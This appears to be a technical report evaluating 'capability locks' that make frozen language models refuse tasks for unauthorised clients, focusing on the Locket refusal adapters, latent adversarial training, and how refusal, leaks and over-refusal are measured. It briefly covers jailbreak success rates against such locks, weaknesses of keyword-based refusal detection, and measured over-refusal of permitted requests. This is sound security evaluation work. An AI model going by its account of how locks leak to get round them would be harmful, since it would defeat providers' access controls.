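# Evaluating capability locks on frozen language models

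## What it means to lock a capability in a frozen model

A capability is the ability to do one kind of task, such as solving mathematics problems or writing database queries. A capability lock makes a language model refuse that kind of task for users who don't have permission, while still answering their other requests. A tester has to check that the model refuses the locked task and still does everything else as well as before. Both checks get harder when a provider locks several capabilities at once.

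The usual setting is a chatbot service, in which a company, the provider, runs one model on its own machines. Clients can only send a prompt (the text of a request) and receive text in return. They never hold a copy of the model. Researchers call this black-box access, or query access. Clients log in, so the provider knows who is asking. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) assumes these conditions. The system it describes, Locket, is the central case here. Locket adds small sets of trained numbers that make the model refuse, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

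### Paid features and dual-use skills

He and colleagues designed Locket with revenue in mind. Chatbot companies sell access in tiers, with a basic model for free users and a better one for subscribers. Locket would let them sell mathematics or coding separately, much as mobile games and business software charge for single features. The commercial case is thin so far. He and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it loses money on its Pro subscriptions. That shows at most that one plan cost more to serve than it brought in, and it doesn't show whether anyone would pay for mathematics by itself. Providers certainly do limit access to whole models by price. BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, offers its Fable 5.1 model to Pro and Max subscribers.

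The other motive is safety. Some skills help both attackers and defenders. The standard example is finding flaws in software. A provider may want to give such a dual-use skill to a bank's security team but not to the general public. He and colleagues also mention this use and milder ones, such as making medical or legal advice unavailable in a country until its regulator approves it.

Anthropic already serves one model with different safeguards to different people. Its *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that accompanied its 1 September release, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has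 vetted.

The cybersecurity block works from outside the weights. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate classifier model then examines that traffic, and the decision to block depends on both the probe's output and the classifier's. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An unauthorised user therefore often gets a weaker answer instead of the refusal that Locket would produce. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs nearly as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

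Two details of this arrangement recur with every kind of lock. The first is over-refusal, the blocking of requests that the user is entitled to make. When Anthropic launched the previous pair of models in June, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. It expects fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1, though still more than with Claude Opus 5, because it chose a wide safety margin. The second is where a capability begins and ends. "Cybersecurity" was too broad a category for Anthropic's purpose, so the company lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which it regards as more commonly an attacker's technique.

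### The lock as a function

He and colleagues define a lock as a function of the capability and the client. Let F = {f₁, …, fₘ} be the capabilities that the provider has chosen to make lockable, C the set of clients and R the set of responses. A lock is then a function from F × C to R:

> lock(f, c) = a valid response, if client c is authorised to use capability f;
>
> lock(f, c) = a refusal, otherwise.

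A capability is also called a "feature", and a lock a "feature-locking technique". A valid response does not have to be correct. If a model solves 40% of a set of mathematics problems without a lock, it should still solve about 40% of them with the lock attached for a client who has paid for mathematics.

The definition is simple because it takes the capability as given, but real prompts don't come labelled with the capability they need. An access-control module looks up which capabilities the client may use. Recognising that a given prompt calls for mathematics, for example, is harder. In Locket, the altered model does this itself. The access-control module attaches one refusal adapter (an added set of weights, explained below) for each capability the client lacks, and the model must then refuse prompts that call for those capabilities and answer the rest.

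The function is also undefined for a prompt that needs two capabilities at once. Suppose a client may use general knowledge but not mathematics, and asks a general-knowledge question that requires a calculation. Refusing the question denies the client general knowledge it may use, but answering it gives the client access to mathematics. He and colleagues let the provider decide where one capability ends and another begins, so the provider can treat mathematics as one capability or split it into algebra and geometry. They warn that overlapping capabilities cause interference, where locking one lowers the score on another.

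Clients differ in which capabilities they lack, so the provider needs a lock for each possible combination. The capabilities locked at the same time for one client form a lock set. With m capabilities there are 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty lock sets, or 15 for four capabilities and 255 for eight. Citing this count, He and colleagues argue against preparing a separate model for every combination. They instead train one adapter per capability, so four capabilities need only four adapters, and combine the adapters as each client requires. This saves work only if combined adapters perform as well as single ones, which has to be tested.

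They set four requirements for a lock:

- *Effective*: the model refuses the capabilities that the client is not authorised to use.
- *Utility-preserving*: authorised capabilities perform as they would with no lock at all.
- *Robust*: clients cannot get round the lock with adversarial prompts or with somebody else's credentials.
- *Scalable*: the lock supports many capabilities and many clients without getting worse.

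*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2026) claims success on all of them in the abstract of its conference version, with a 100% refusal rate, a utility loss of at most 7% and an attack success rate of at most 5%. This report covers effectiveness, utility and scalability. It treats robustness against adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, only as background because that topic has a large literature of its own.

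Effectiveness and utility mean little apart from each other, because a model can be perfectly effective by refusing every prompt or preserve utility perfectly by refusing nothing. Scalability requires both on every lock set that a provider might use.

### Weights, adapters and the frozen model

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and the numbers in them are its weights. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights. To process a prompt, the computer turns the words into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another, and the result determines the next word. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on a great many examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the output.

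Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. A developer could lock mathematics by fine-tuning the whole model on mathematics problems paired with refusals. Password locking normally uses fine-tuning to train a model to perform a task only when the prompt contains a secret string. But the model uses the same weights for every task, so changes that teach it to refuse mathematics can also make its summaries worse. The change is also permanent, so a provider with a hundred kinds of client would need to store and serve a hundred altered models.

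A low-rank adapter avoids rewriting the weights. Take one weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns. The developer leaves W alone and trains a correction ΔW of the same shape, so that the model computes with

> W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA.

B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can act in. A small r also means the adapter has few weights. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, which He and colleagues use, B and A together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. Over the whole model, one Locket adapter has 120 million weights for the 7B models they tested and 130 million for an 8B model, between 1.6% and 1.7% of the original.

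The original model is frozen, meaning that locking does not change its weights, W. The provider can therefore keep a single copy and attach the adapters that match each client's permissions. Removing the adapters restores the original model, so evaluators can run the same test with and without them and attribute any difference in score to the adapters. But freezing W does not guarantee that the locked model keeps its other skills, because the client's answers come from W′, and a badly made ΔW can ruin them even though W is unchanged.

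Freezing also means that the capability stays in the base weights. Anyone who has those weights can run them without the adapter, so they need no attack. The lock therefore works only if users are limited to sending queries. He and colleagues similarly note that earlier researchers who had the weights restored locked capabilities by fine-tuning, which a client who can only send prompts cannot do.

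This assumption fails for models whose developers publish the weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) object to Locket and similar designs because the developer must either withhold some of the weights or distribute extra ones securely, and neither suits an open release well. They instead build the lock in during the first round of training, so their method cannot be added to a finished model. Their objection matters little for a company that keeps its weights private, which is the case Locket is meant for.

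### Locket's test bed

He and colleagues test their locks on four capabilities, using a public dataset for each. MATH contains hard mathematics problems. SQL Create Context tests writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. SAMSum tests summarising chat conversations, and MMLU is a broad exam in subjects that include law, history and psychology. The researchers score MATH and MMLU by accuracy, the share of correct answers, and SQL and SAMSum by Rouge-1, which measures how many single words the model's text shares with a reference text. All scores run from 0 to 1. The last three columns below give each model's baseline.

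| Capability | Dataset | Training items, as listed | Test items, as listed | DeepSeek-7B-Math | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 7,500 | 5,000 | 0.40 | – | 0.28 |
| SQL | SQL Create Context | 62,861 | 15,716 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Summaries | SAMSum | 819 | 14,732 | 0.23 | – | 0.32 |
| General knowledge | MMLU | 99,842 | 14,042 | 0.53 | – | 0.67 |

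The SAMSum row in He and colleagues' table looks wrong, because it swaps the training and test counts. *SAMSum Corpus* (Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, gives 14,732 conversations for training, 818 for validation and 819 for testing, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SAMSum Corpus* has the same figures. The swap may be a slip in the table, or He and colleagues may have trained on the small part and tested on the large one. Their training schedule is consistent with either, since 819 conversations are plenty for the 100 steps of two examples each that they report. The difference matters mainly for precision. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a summary score from 819 conversations is about four times as noisy as one from 14,732.

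The other datasets, at their listed sizes, are large enough to detect small losses. If He and colleagues scored every item, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.014 for an accuracy of 0.40 on 5,000 mathematics problems, and about ±0.008 for an accuracy of 0.53 on MMLU. A fall of two or three percentage points on MMLU would then be hard to attribute to the choice of questions alone.

SAMSum has another weakness as a measure of summarising. Linguists wrote its conversations in the style of messenger chats, and each has only one reference summary. In one short exchange, Amanda offers Jerry some cookies, and the reference is "Amanda baked cookies and will bring Jerry some tomorrow." A good summary that used different words would score lower. Gliwa and colleagues had linguists rate machine-written summaries from −1 to 1. Summaries of conversations averaged about −0.5 and those of news articles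 0.18, even though the conversation summaries had higher Rouge-1 scores (43.5 against 39.8, out of 100). The models dated from 2019, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, a Rouge-1 score that holds steady under a lock is only modest evidence that the summaries are as good as before.

The four capabilities overlap. MMLU, the test of general knowledge, includes mathematics questions, and the definition leaves open whether a client with a lock on mathematics but full rights to general knowledge should be able to answer them. This overlap makes the test bed more realistic, but it also makes it hard to tell whether some of the points lost on MMLU are a fault of the lock.

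The three main models are DeepSeek-7B-Math, which specialises in mathematics, DeepSeek-7B-Coder, which specialises in programming, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general conversational model. All three are small, and their developers described them in 2024 papers. DeepSeek-7B-Coder comes with instructions to refuse anything other than coding, so He and colleagues test it on SQL alone. This leaves nine pairs of model and capability, and they can check whether locking one capability damages another on only the other two models. They also run a shorter trial on a version of Llama-3-70B-Instruct that stores each weight in four bits to save memory. This model has about nine times as many weights as the 8B model.

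## How a refusal adapter is trained and attached

Every Locket adapter is trained the same way except for the task data. For mathematics, training starts with an adapter that has no effect on the frozen model. It then adjusts the adapter's weights until the model refuses mathematics problems and answers everything else much as before.

### The training data

He and colleagues train on two sets of examples. One set teaches the model to refuse. Each example in this set has a prompt x, a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r. For the mathematics adapter, x is a problem from MATH, r is the dataset's correct solution, and c is always "Sorry, you are not authorized to use the capabilities needed to solve this problem". A provider can therefore turn any dataset of questions and good answers into training data for a lock by writing one refusal sentence.

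The other set protects the skills that clients may still use. It comes from UltraChat, a public collection of general conversations, and He and colleagues list 165,298 of them for training.

A program can count refusals by searching for the fixed sentence, whereas refusals in many different wordings would need a person or a second model to read them. In their jailbreak tests, He and colleagues search for words such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "unable", and count any answer without them as a successful attack. But a word search can't distinguish a proper refusal from the output of a broken model. When He and colleagues merged several adapters without limiting their strength, the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, ...", which the search would also count as a refusal. The sentence is also the same for every capability, so if a client has three locks attached and the model wrongly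 refuses a question, the client can't tell from the text which lock is at fault.

The refusal sentence also matters for the scores on locked tasks, because Rouge-1 gives credit for the common words it shares with many summaries. Against the eight-word summary "Tom is going to the cinema with Ann", Locket's refusal would score about 0.18, because both contain "to" and "the". Yet He and colleagues report 0.00 for locked summaries, probably because they give any refusal a score of zero without running Rouge-1 on it. That is sensible, but the result then depends on how well their program detects refusals.

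Neither set is designed to include hard cases at the edge of a capability. The mathematics adapter learns to refuse MATH problems and leave general chat alone, but it isn't deliberately trained on cases in between, such as a history question that needs a subtraction. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes a different way to train an adapter to control access to databases. Each training example gives the user a role, and the correct output is either an SQL query or "Access Denied", depending on what that role may see. About half the examples are denials, so the adapter is trained to distinguish forbidden requests from similar permitted ones. A Locket adapter only learns to refuse, which is simpler, but its training doesn't specify where the boundary of the capability lies.

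The data for one task can also overlap with another. MMLU includes mathematics questions, so training the general-knowledge adapter on it pairs those questions with refusals, and a client who has paid for mathematics may lose part of that ability. He and colleagues suggest removing overlapping examples before training, but leave this to later work.

### Staying close to the frozen model

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Locket's loss is the sum of two parts, one for utility and one for refusal:

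> L_lock = L_utility + L_robust

The utility part compares the model with its adapter, π_θ, to the frozen model, π_θ′, on the chat data:

> L_utility = average over the chat data of KL( π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_θ′(y | x) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two models give every possible next word the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. For two sets of probabilities P and Q,

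> KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / Q(w) ), summed over every possible next word w.

The order of P and Q in the KL divergence matters. Suppose a client asks a harmless question, and the frozen model gives "Sorry" a one-in-a-million chance of being the first word. The adapter raises that to one in ten and scales the other words down evenly. The KL is about 1.06 with the adapted model first, as He and colleagues write it for Locket, and about 0.11 with the frozen model first. Locket's order therefore penalises stray refusals much more heavily, which helps reduce over-refusal.

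Locket takes most of this recipe from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues' *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which used it to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. They put the frozen model first in the KL term. They also tried a simpler way of preserving utility, training the model on the chat dataset's own answers, but found that KL generally worked better. They suggest that a strong model may already write better answers than the dataset contains, so training it to copy them would make it worse, while KL only keeps it close to its own earlier behaviour.

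The KL term protects utility only on prompts that resemble the chat data. He et al. chose that data to be unrelated to any lockable capability, so while the mathematics adapter trains, the loss includes no SQL tasks or exam questions to protect those skills. The adapter could damage SQL without raising the loss much. Only the scores on unlocked tasks can show whether the protection carries over. A skill missing from both the chat data and the four test sets, such as translation into a rare language, may have no protection in training and no test afterwards. If some of the chats do ask for summaries, the summary adapter gets contradictory training, because one part of the loss rewards answering and the other rewards refusing.

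### Refusing under perturbation

The refusal part of the loss raises the probability of the fixed sentence and lowers that of the correct solution. It does so while something disturbs the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes on the way from the prompt to the next word. Call the disturbance δ. For one example, the loss is

> L_evade(c, r; δ) = −log π_θ(c | x, δ) − log( 1 − π_θ(r | x, δ) )

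where π_θ(c | x, δ) is the probability of answer c to prompt x when δ is added to the activations. The first term is about 2.3 when the refusal has a probability of 0.1, and about 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.99. The second term grows as the correct solution becomes more likely.

Taken literally, the second term would have almost no effect on a long solution. Even an unlocked model is very unlikely to write one particular 200-word solution word for word, so the term starts near zero. In their experiments on making models forget, Sheshadri and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to one word at a time, and Locket's code presumably does something similar.

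One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of mathematics problems. For each, search for the δ that makes the model most likely to give the solution and least likely to refuse. This means minimising the same loss with c and r swapped.
2. Make the search in 16 small moves. The length of δ must stay within a budget, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and if a move takes it past ε, shrink it back.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the adapter so that the model refuses anyway. In the same update, keep the KL on the chat data low. Sheshadri and colleagues compute that KL with no disturbance, and He and colleagues' formula has none either.

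This method is called latent adversarial training because the disturbance acts inside the model. Ordinary refusal training covers only the prompts in the dataset. A jailbreak rewords or pads a prompt so that the activations shift to a point where the model no longer refuses. Latent adversarial training produces such shifts directly, including ones that no known jailbreak causes, and trains the model to refuse under them. A budget limits the size of the disturbance. If the budget is too small, the adapter learns nothing new. If it is too large, the disturbed activations may no longer represent a mathematics problem, and the adapter may learn to refuse almost anything.

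Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models that He and colleagues later used. After plain refusal training, PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 14.3% of the time. Adding disturbances to the training lowered the rate to 3.3%, but the training then took about nine times as much computing.

Adversarial refusal training also lowered the model's general knowledge score, although the aim was only to stop harmful answers. MMLU was 0.638 before training, 0.639 after plain refusal training and 0.613 after the adversarial version. When Locket's mathematics lock lowers MMLU by two or three points, He and colleagues attribute the drop to the mathematics questions in MMLU, but the training method could be the cause instead. A tester can check this by looking at the MMLU score under the SQL lock, which is trained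 the same way but overlaps far less with the exam.

### The settings

He and colleagues train each rank-64 adapter for 100 steps with a batch size of 2. The disturbances act on the embedding, where words first become numbers, and on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Dropout of 0.1 switches off a random tenth of the adapter's inputs at each step, a common way to keep it from memorising examples.

He and colleagues state on the download page for Locket's MMLU adapter that it corrects both the model's attention matrices, which combine information from different words, and its MLP matrices, which process each word's numbers separately. The adapters in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* have rank 16 and by default correct only two kinds of attention matrix. Locket's larger adapters have more parameters for learning a refusal, but they can also interfere with each other in more matrices when the provider merges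 them.

The adapters also use RSLoRA, a LoRA variant that multiplies the correction BA by α/√r. With α and r both at 64, the multiplier is 8. The provider can lower this multiplier after training, and the released MMLU adapter runs at 0.7 of its full strength.

The paper's list of settings leaves out the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and the value of ε. Anyone repeating the training would have to find both in the code or by trial. A different ε could change the results, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the size of the disturbance had a strong influence and chose it by testing several values.

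Training lasts only 100 steps. If each batch holds two task prompts, the adapter trains on 200 of them, which is under 3% of MATH's training problems and about 0.3% of the SQL examples. At two chats per batch, it trains on about one in 800 of the UltraChat conversations, so the size of that dataset matters little.

Short training probably helps utility, because the weights have little time to move, but it makes effectiveness harder to interpret. With 200 examples, an adapter may learn the format of the prompts more than the skill they require. He and colleagues' sample prompt for the SQL adapter has a rigid layout, with a table definition under the heading "Context", then the heading "Question", and finally "SQL:". If all the training prompts look like this, the adapter could learn to refuse the layout. It would then score perfectly on test prompts with the same layout but might still write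 a query for someone who asked in ordinary English. The low success rate of jailbreaks, some of which rewrite the whole prompt, is evidence against this. A more direct test would be to reword the SQL questions in ordinary English and check whether the model still refuses.

### One request through the service

Suppose a client pays only for SQL. The payment goes to an authorisation module, which adds SQL to the client's profile. When the client logs in, the access control module reads the profile and finds that mathematics, summaries and general knowledge are missing. It selects the refusal adapters for those three, merges them with a limit on their combined strength, and attaches the result to the frozen model.

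The client now asks how many staff have the first name Ludie and includes a definition of the staff table. No SQL lock is attached, so the model should write the query. A second client, who hasn't paid for SQL, sends the same text and should get the fixed refusal. He et al. demonstrate the SQL adapter with this question.

Because the access control module never reads the question, a service can fail in two separate ways. The module can attach the wrong adapters, or the right adapters can refuse the wrong prompts. The refusal and utility scores from He and colleagues were measured on models with the intended adapters attached, so they cover only the second failure.

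A failed profile lookup could be serious, because the bare model has every capability unlocked and the client would get all of them if the module attached no adapters. A careful provider would attach all the adapters by default and remove one only after confirming that the client has paid for the capability it blocks. He et al. attach adapters once per session, at login, so a client who buys access to mathematics mid-session would have to wait for the module to merge and attach a new set.

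*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes an unrelated system, also called LOCKET, that is meant to stop models leaking private data and handles a failed check differently. Users put a secret key in the prompt. The frozen model processes the prompt with the key, and a small network uses the result to choose one adapter. The system then removes the key and generates the answer with that adapter. If the key is missing or invalid, the system uses a restricted adapter, so an error leaves the user with less access. Because users can share a key with anyone, He and colleagues rely on the provider's login system instead, although a paying client can still share an account.

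## Measuring refusal on locked tasks

When an unauthorised client sends a mathematics problem, a working lock returns the refusal sentence. A tester can check for this by grading the replies as attempts at the task, searching them for refusal words, or having a judge read each one. These methods can give different results, so a lock may look better or worse than it is.

### Three ways to score a reply

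He et al. rely on the task score. They run the locked model on the capability's test set, mark the replies as they would for an unlocked model, and call the lock effective if the score is 0.00. This measures whether the client gets correct answers, which is what a provider cares about most. But they also subtract the score from 100 and call the result a refusal rate. This counts every wrong answer as a refusal, so a rate of 100% means only that no reply earned any marks. DeepSeek-7B-Math solves 40% of the MATH problems with no lock attached, so its refusal rate by this formula is already 60%.

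A search for refusal words takes just as little compute and looks for the refusal itself. A judge, usually a second language model, is slower but can consider the whole reply. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer or refuse according to the user's job in a company. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to classify each reply as granting or denying the request.

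The table below applies the three methods to five invented replies to the problem "If 5x + 6 = 36, what is x?" This is the sample prompt for Locket's mathematics lock on the website of FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models. The word search looks for "sorry", "I cannot" and "unable". The last column gives a careful judge's verdict.

| Reply | Task score | Word search | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
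| Sorry, you are not authorized to use the capabilities needed to solve this problem. | 0 | Refusal | Refusal |
| x = 5. | 0 | Answer | Wrong answer |
| Subtract 6 from both sides, then divide by 5. | 0 | Answer | Correct method, no result |
| Sorry for the wait. 5x = 30, so x = 6. | 1 | Refusal | Correct answer |
| That isn't part of your plan. | 0 | Answer | Refusal |

The task score misses leaks in which the reply explains the method and leaves only the arithmetic to the client. If the model apologizes and then gives a solution, that is also a leak, but the word search misses it. Something very similar happened in the database tests of *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, where smaller models such as Mistral-7B occasionally began with "Access Denied" and then wrote all or part of the forbidden query.

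A judge that misreads one refusal in a hundred as an answer would report about 50 leaks in 5,000 replies from a perfect lock, enough to hide a real leak rate of one in a thousand. Locket refuses with a fixed sentence, which makes a simpler check possible. A program can test whether the whole reply equals that sentence, and a person can read the few that don't. This test would flag both the apology with a solution attached and an endless string of "sorry". Testers who have the weights could also train a probe on the model's internal states, but a client receives only the text.

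### Locket's result with one lock

He and colleagues locked one capability at a time and report a score of 0.00 on the locked task for all nine pairs of model and capability. Their download pages for the DeepSeek-7B-Math adapters give similar figures. Locking lowers the mathematics score from 0.42 to 0.00 on the page hosted by FriendliAI, and it lowers SQL from 0.93 to 0.00 and MMLU from 0.49 to 0.00 on the researchers' own pages. The unlocked scores differ slightly from those in the paper, partly because the MMLU figure excludes the mathematics subjects. The pages therefore probably report a separate run, which is a modest replication by the same researchers.

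A score of zero is stronger evidence of refusal on some tasks than on others. MMLU offers four options per question, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 0.25, or roughly 3,500 correct answers on the 14,042 test questions. A model that still chose letters could score near zero only if it could identify the right answers and avoided them. A score of 0.00 therefore means that the locked model has almost entirely stopped giving answers that the scoring program can read. Broken output could also cause this, so somebody still has to read the replies.

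SQL gives similar evidence. Even a wrong query usually shares words such as SELECT and FROM with the reference query, so a model that kept writing bad SQL would still score above zero on Rouge-1.

Mathematics has no such floor, so a model that had lost the ability to do algebra could attempt every problem and still score close to zero. The score alone therefore can't distinguish refusal from a loss of skill. According to the download pages for the other three locks, the model refuses every test request. The mathematics page describes the adapter as refusing mathematics, but the only result it gives is that the score drops to zero. Counting exact refusal sentences would show how often the model actually refused.

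### How much a zero rules out

A finite test can't prove that a lock never leaks, but it can limit how often. Suppose the locked model would correctly answer a share p of all problems like those in the test. The chance of seeing no correct answers among n independent problems is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

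MATH has 5,000 test problems. If He and colleagues scored all of them and found no correct answers, p is at most about 0.06%. If they had scored only 100 problems and found none correct, p could be nearly 3%.

But 0.00 is rounded, so it could represent up to 24 correct answers in 5,000. With 24, the upper bound would be about 0.7%, more than ten times the bound for zero correct answers. At that rate, a client who sent 1,000 problems might get seven solutions. Reporting a count, such as "0 of 5,000", would remove the doubt.

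Neither bound applies to requests unlike those in the test. MATH consists of competition-style problems with definite answers. A client might ask the model to check a household budget or explain a proof, and testing the lock on 5,000 more MATH problems would not show how it handles those requests.

The score also misses replies in which the model tried to answer but was wrong. It is roughly the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on them. If the model answered 1% of the mathematics problems with its usual accuracy of 0.40, the score would be 0.004, which rounds to 0.00. A provider who wants to know how often the locked model fails to refuse needs the share of questions answered, which is 1% in this example.

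Randomness in the replies is another possible source of leaks. He and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next word. At temperature 1, it draws each word at random according to the probabilities. Suppose "Sorry" has a 60% chance of being the first word and every other opening leads to an answer. The model would then answer four times in ten at temperature 1, but a test at temperature zero would show only refusals.

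He and colleagues therefore made ten runs at temperature 1, using DeepSeek-7B-Math with the general-knowledge lock attached. The score on locked requests was at most 1%, give or take one percentage point. The model's normal accuracy is 0.53, so a score of 1% would mean it answered about 2% of the questions. That is good evidence that the refusals don't depend on always taking the most probable word, at least for this lock. The team did not repeat the check with the mathematics, SQL or summary locks, or on another model.

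Against prompts written to get past the lock, they report a success rate of at most 5%.

### Why a refusal can score above zero

The 0.00 for summaries needs a different explanation because, as in the earlier cinema example, a refusal can earn some credit. In the usual form of Rouge-1, for a reply of a words and a reference of b words with s words in common, the score is

> Rouge-1 = 2s / (a + b)

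Locket's refusal sentence has 14 words. If it shares one word, such as "the", with a 15-word reference summary, it scores 2/29, or about 0.07.

He and colleagues happened to find the same average. On the page for the summary lock, which FriendliAI also hosts, they report a Rouge-1 score of about 0.07 for the locked model and 0.28 for the unlocked one. They explain that the locked model refused every dialogue, so the 0.07 comes entirely from words that the refusals share with the reference summaries. They therefore tune this lock by its refusal rate and treat the locked model's summarising ability as zero.

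That average supports the earlier explanation of the paper's 0.00, that He and colleagues probably gave refused summaries a zero, although the paper's description of its metrics has no such rule. For SQL, the plain average can round to 0.00 without that rule, because a reference query such as `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM staff WHERE first_name = 'Ludie'` has no words in common with the refusal.

The difference is harmless for a complete lock, provided the model really did refuse every dialogue, but it matters for a partial one. If the model refused half the dialogues and summarised the rest normally, its average score would be about 0.175, midway between 0.07 and 0.28. A model that refused nothing but wrote worse summaries could get the same score. The formula that subtracts the score from 100 would give even the complete lock a "refusal rate" of only 93%.

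### Wrongly answered and wrongly refused

A model that refuses everything would pass all the tests so far. To catch it, a tester also has to send requests that the client is entitled to make and sort the results into four groups:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Client is not authorised | Correct refusal | Wrongly answered (a leak) |
| Client is authorised | Wrongly refused (over-refusal) | Correctly allowed |

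Locket's zeros apply only to the top row. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* covers both rows, in a setting where a question's topic alone doesn't determine whether it is allowed. It uses two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and gives each database four roles, ranging from full access to very little. A program checks which tables and columns each question needs and labels it "permit" or "deny" for each role, so the same question can be allowed for one user and forbidden for another.

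Precision and recall measure how accurately the model refuses forbidden requests. Precision is the share of refusals that were justified, so it falls when the model refuses permitted requests. Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, so it falls when the model answers them.

| System | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, deciding and writing the query in one step | Spider | 0.912 | 0.708 |
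| GPT-4o-mini, with a second step that checks the query | Spider | 0.893 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shown a few examples | Spider | 0.996 | 0.568 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | Spider | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | BIRD | 0.562 | 0.807 |

One number isn't enough to measure refusal. Almost all of Llama 3.1's refusals were justified, yet it answered 43% of the forbidden requests. The fine-tuned Mistral did well on both measures on Spider. Out of 1,000 requests, half of them forbidden, it would answer about 36 that it should refuse and refuse about 32 that it should answer. On BIRD, which has more complex databases and longer access rules, those numbers rise to 97 and 314. Scores of zero on familiar test sets may also not hold for other requests.

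Precision also depends on how many of the requests are forbidden. Suppose the fine-tuned Mistral kept both its error rates from Spider, but only 50 of the 1,000 requests were forbidden. It would correctly refuse about 46 of those and wrongly refuse about 60 of the 950 permitted ones. Its precision would drop from 0.94 to about 0.43 with no change in the model. Most clients of a paid service probably ask mainly for things they have paid for, so precision measured on a balanced test would overstate the lock's precision in use. The two error rates don't depend on the share of forbidden requests, because each is calculated within its own row of the table.

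Almheiri and colleagues found that, on one of their datasets, models that wrote either a full answer or a refusal wrongly granted 24% to 34% of invalid requests and wrongly denied 17% to 23% of valid ones. RoBERTa Large, a classifier in the same study, wrongly denied only 5% of valid requests but wrongly granted 58% of invalid ones. Measuring only over-refusal would have missed this high rate of wrongly granted requests.

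The names of the errors are easy to mix up. Almheiri and colleagues use "false positive" to mean access wrongly granted, but in a study that treats refusal as the positive result, it means access wrongly denied. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* may contain such a mix-up. In a further test on BIRD, it groups the access rules by length and adds a leakage rate, defined as the rate of queries permitted against the rules. With long rules, the two-step GPT system has a recall of 0.974, so it should have let through 2.6% of forbidden queries, but the leakage rate in the same row is 33%.

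The figures fit together if leakage is a share of all queries and the "permit" and "deny" labels are swapped either in the leakage column or in the precision and recall columns. On that assumption, the figures for both GPT systems imply the same mix of permitted and forbidden queries at each of the three lengths, which would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. If the labels are swapped in the precision and recall columns throughout the study, then 314 of Mistral's errors on BIRD were leaks and 97 were wrongful refusals. On Spider, Mistral's two kinds of error are nearly equal, so a swap would make little difference. A table of the four raw counts would have let readers tell which labels, if any, were swapped.

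Some services also need a result between answering and refusing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a set of 11,000 questions for a company assistant, each with a different reference answer for each of five departments. Their method leaves the weights frozen and uses sample questions to work out the typical activations for each department. When a user's question produces activations far from those typical of the user's department, the system shifts the activations towards the typical ones, or refuses if they are too far away.

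The researchers measure a violation rate and a satisfaction score. The violation rate is how often terms restricted to other departments appear in the output. For the satisfaction score, another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judges whether the reply does what the user was entitled to ask for. The researchers repeat the judging with several wordings of the instructions and average the results. The table compares their method with writing the access rules into the prompt.

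| Model | Violation rate, rules in prompt | Satisfaction, rules in prompt | Violation rate, shifted activations | Satisfaction, shifted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.021 | 0.761 | 0.007 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 0.840 | 0.009 | 0.839 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.033 | 0.812 | 0.005 | 0.752 |

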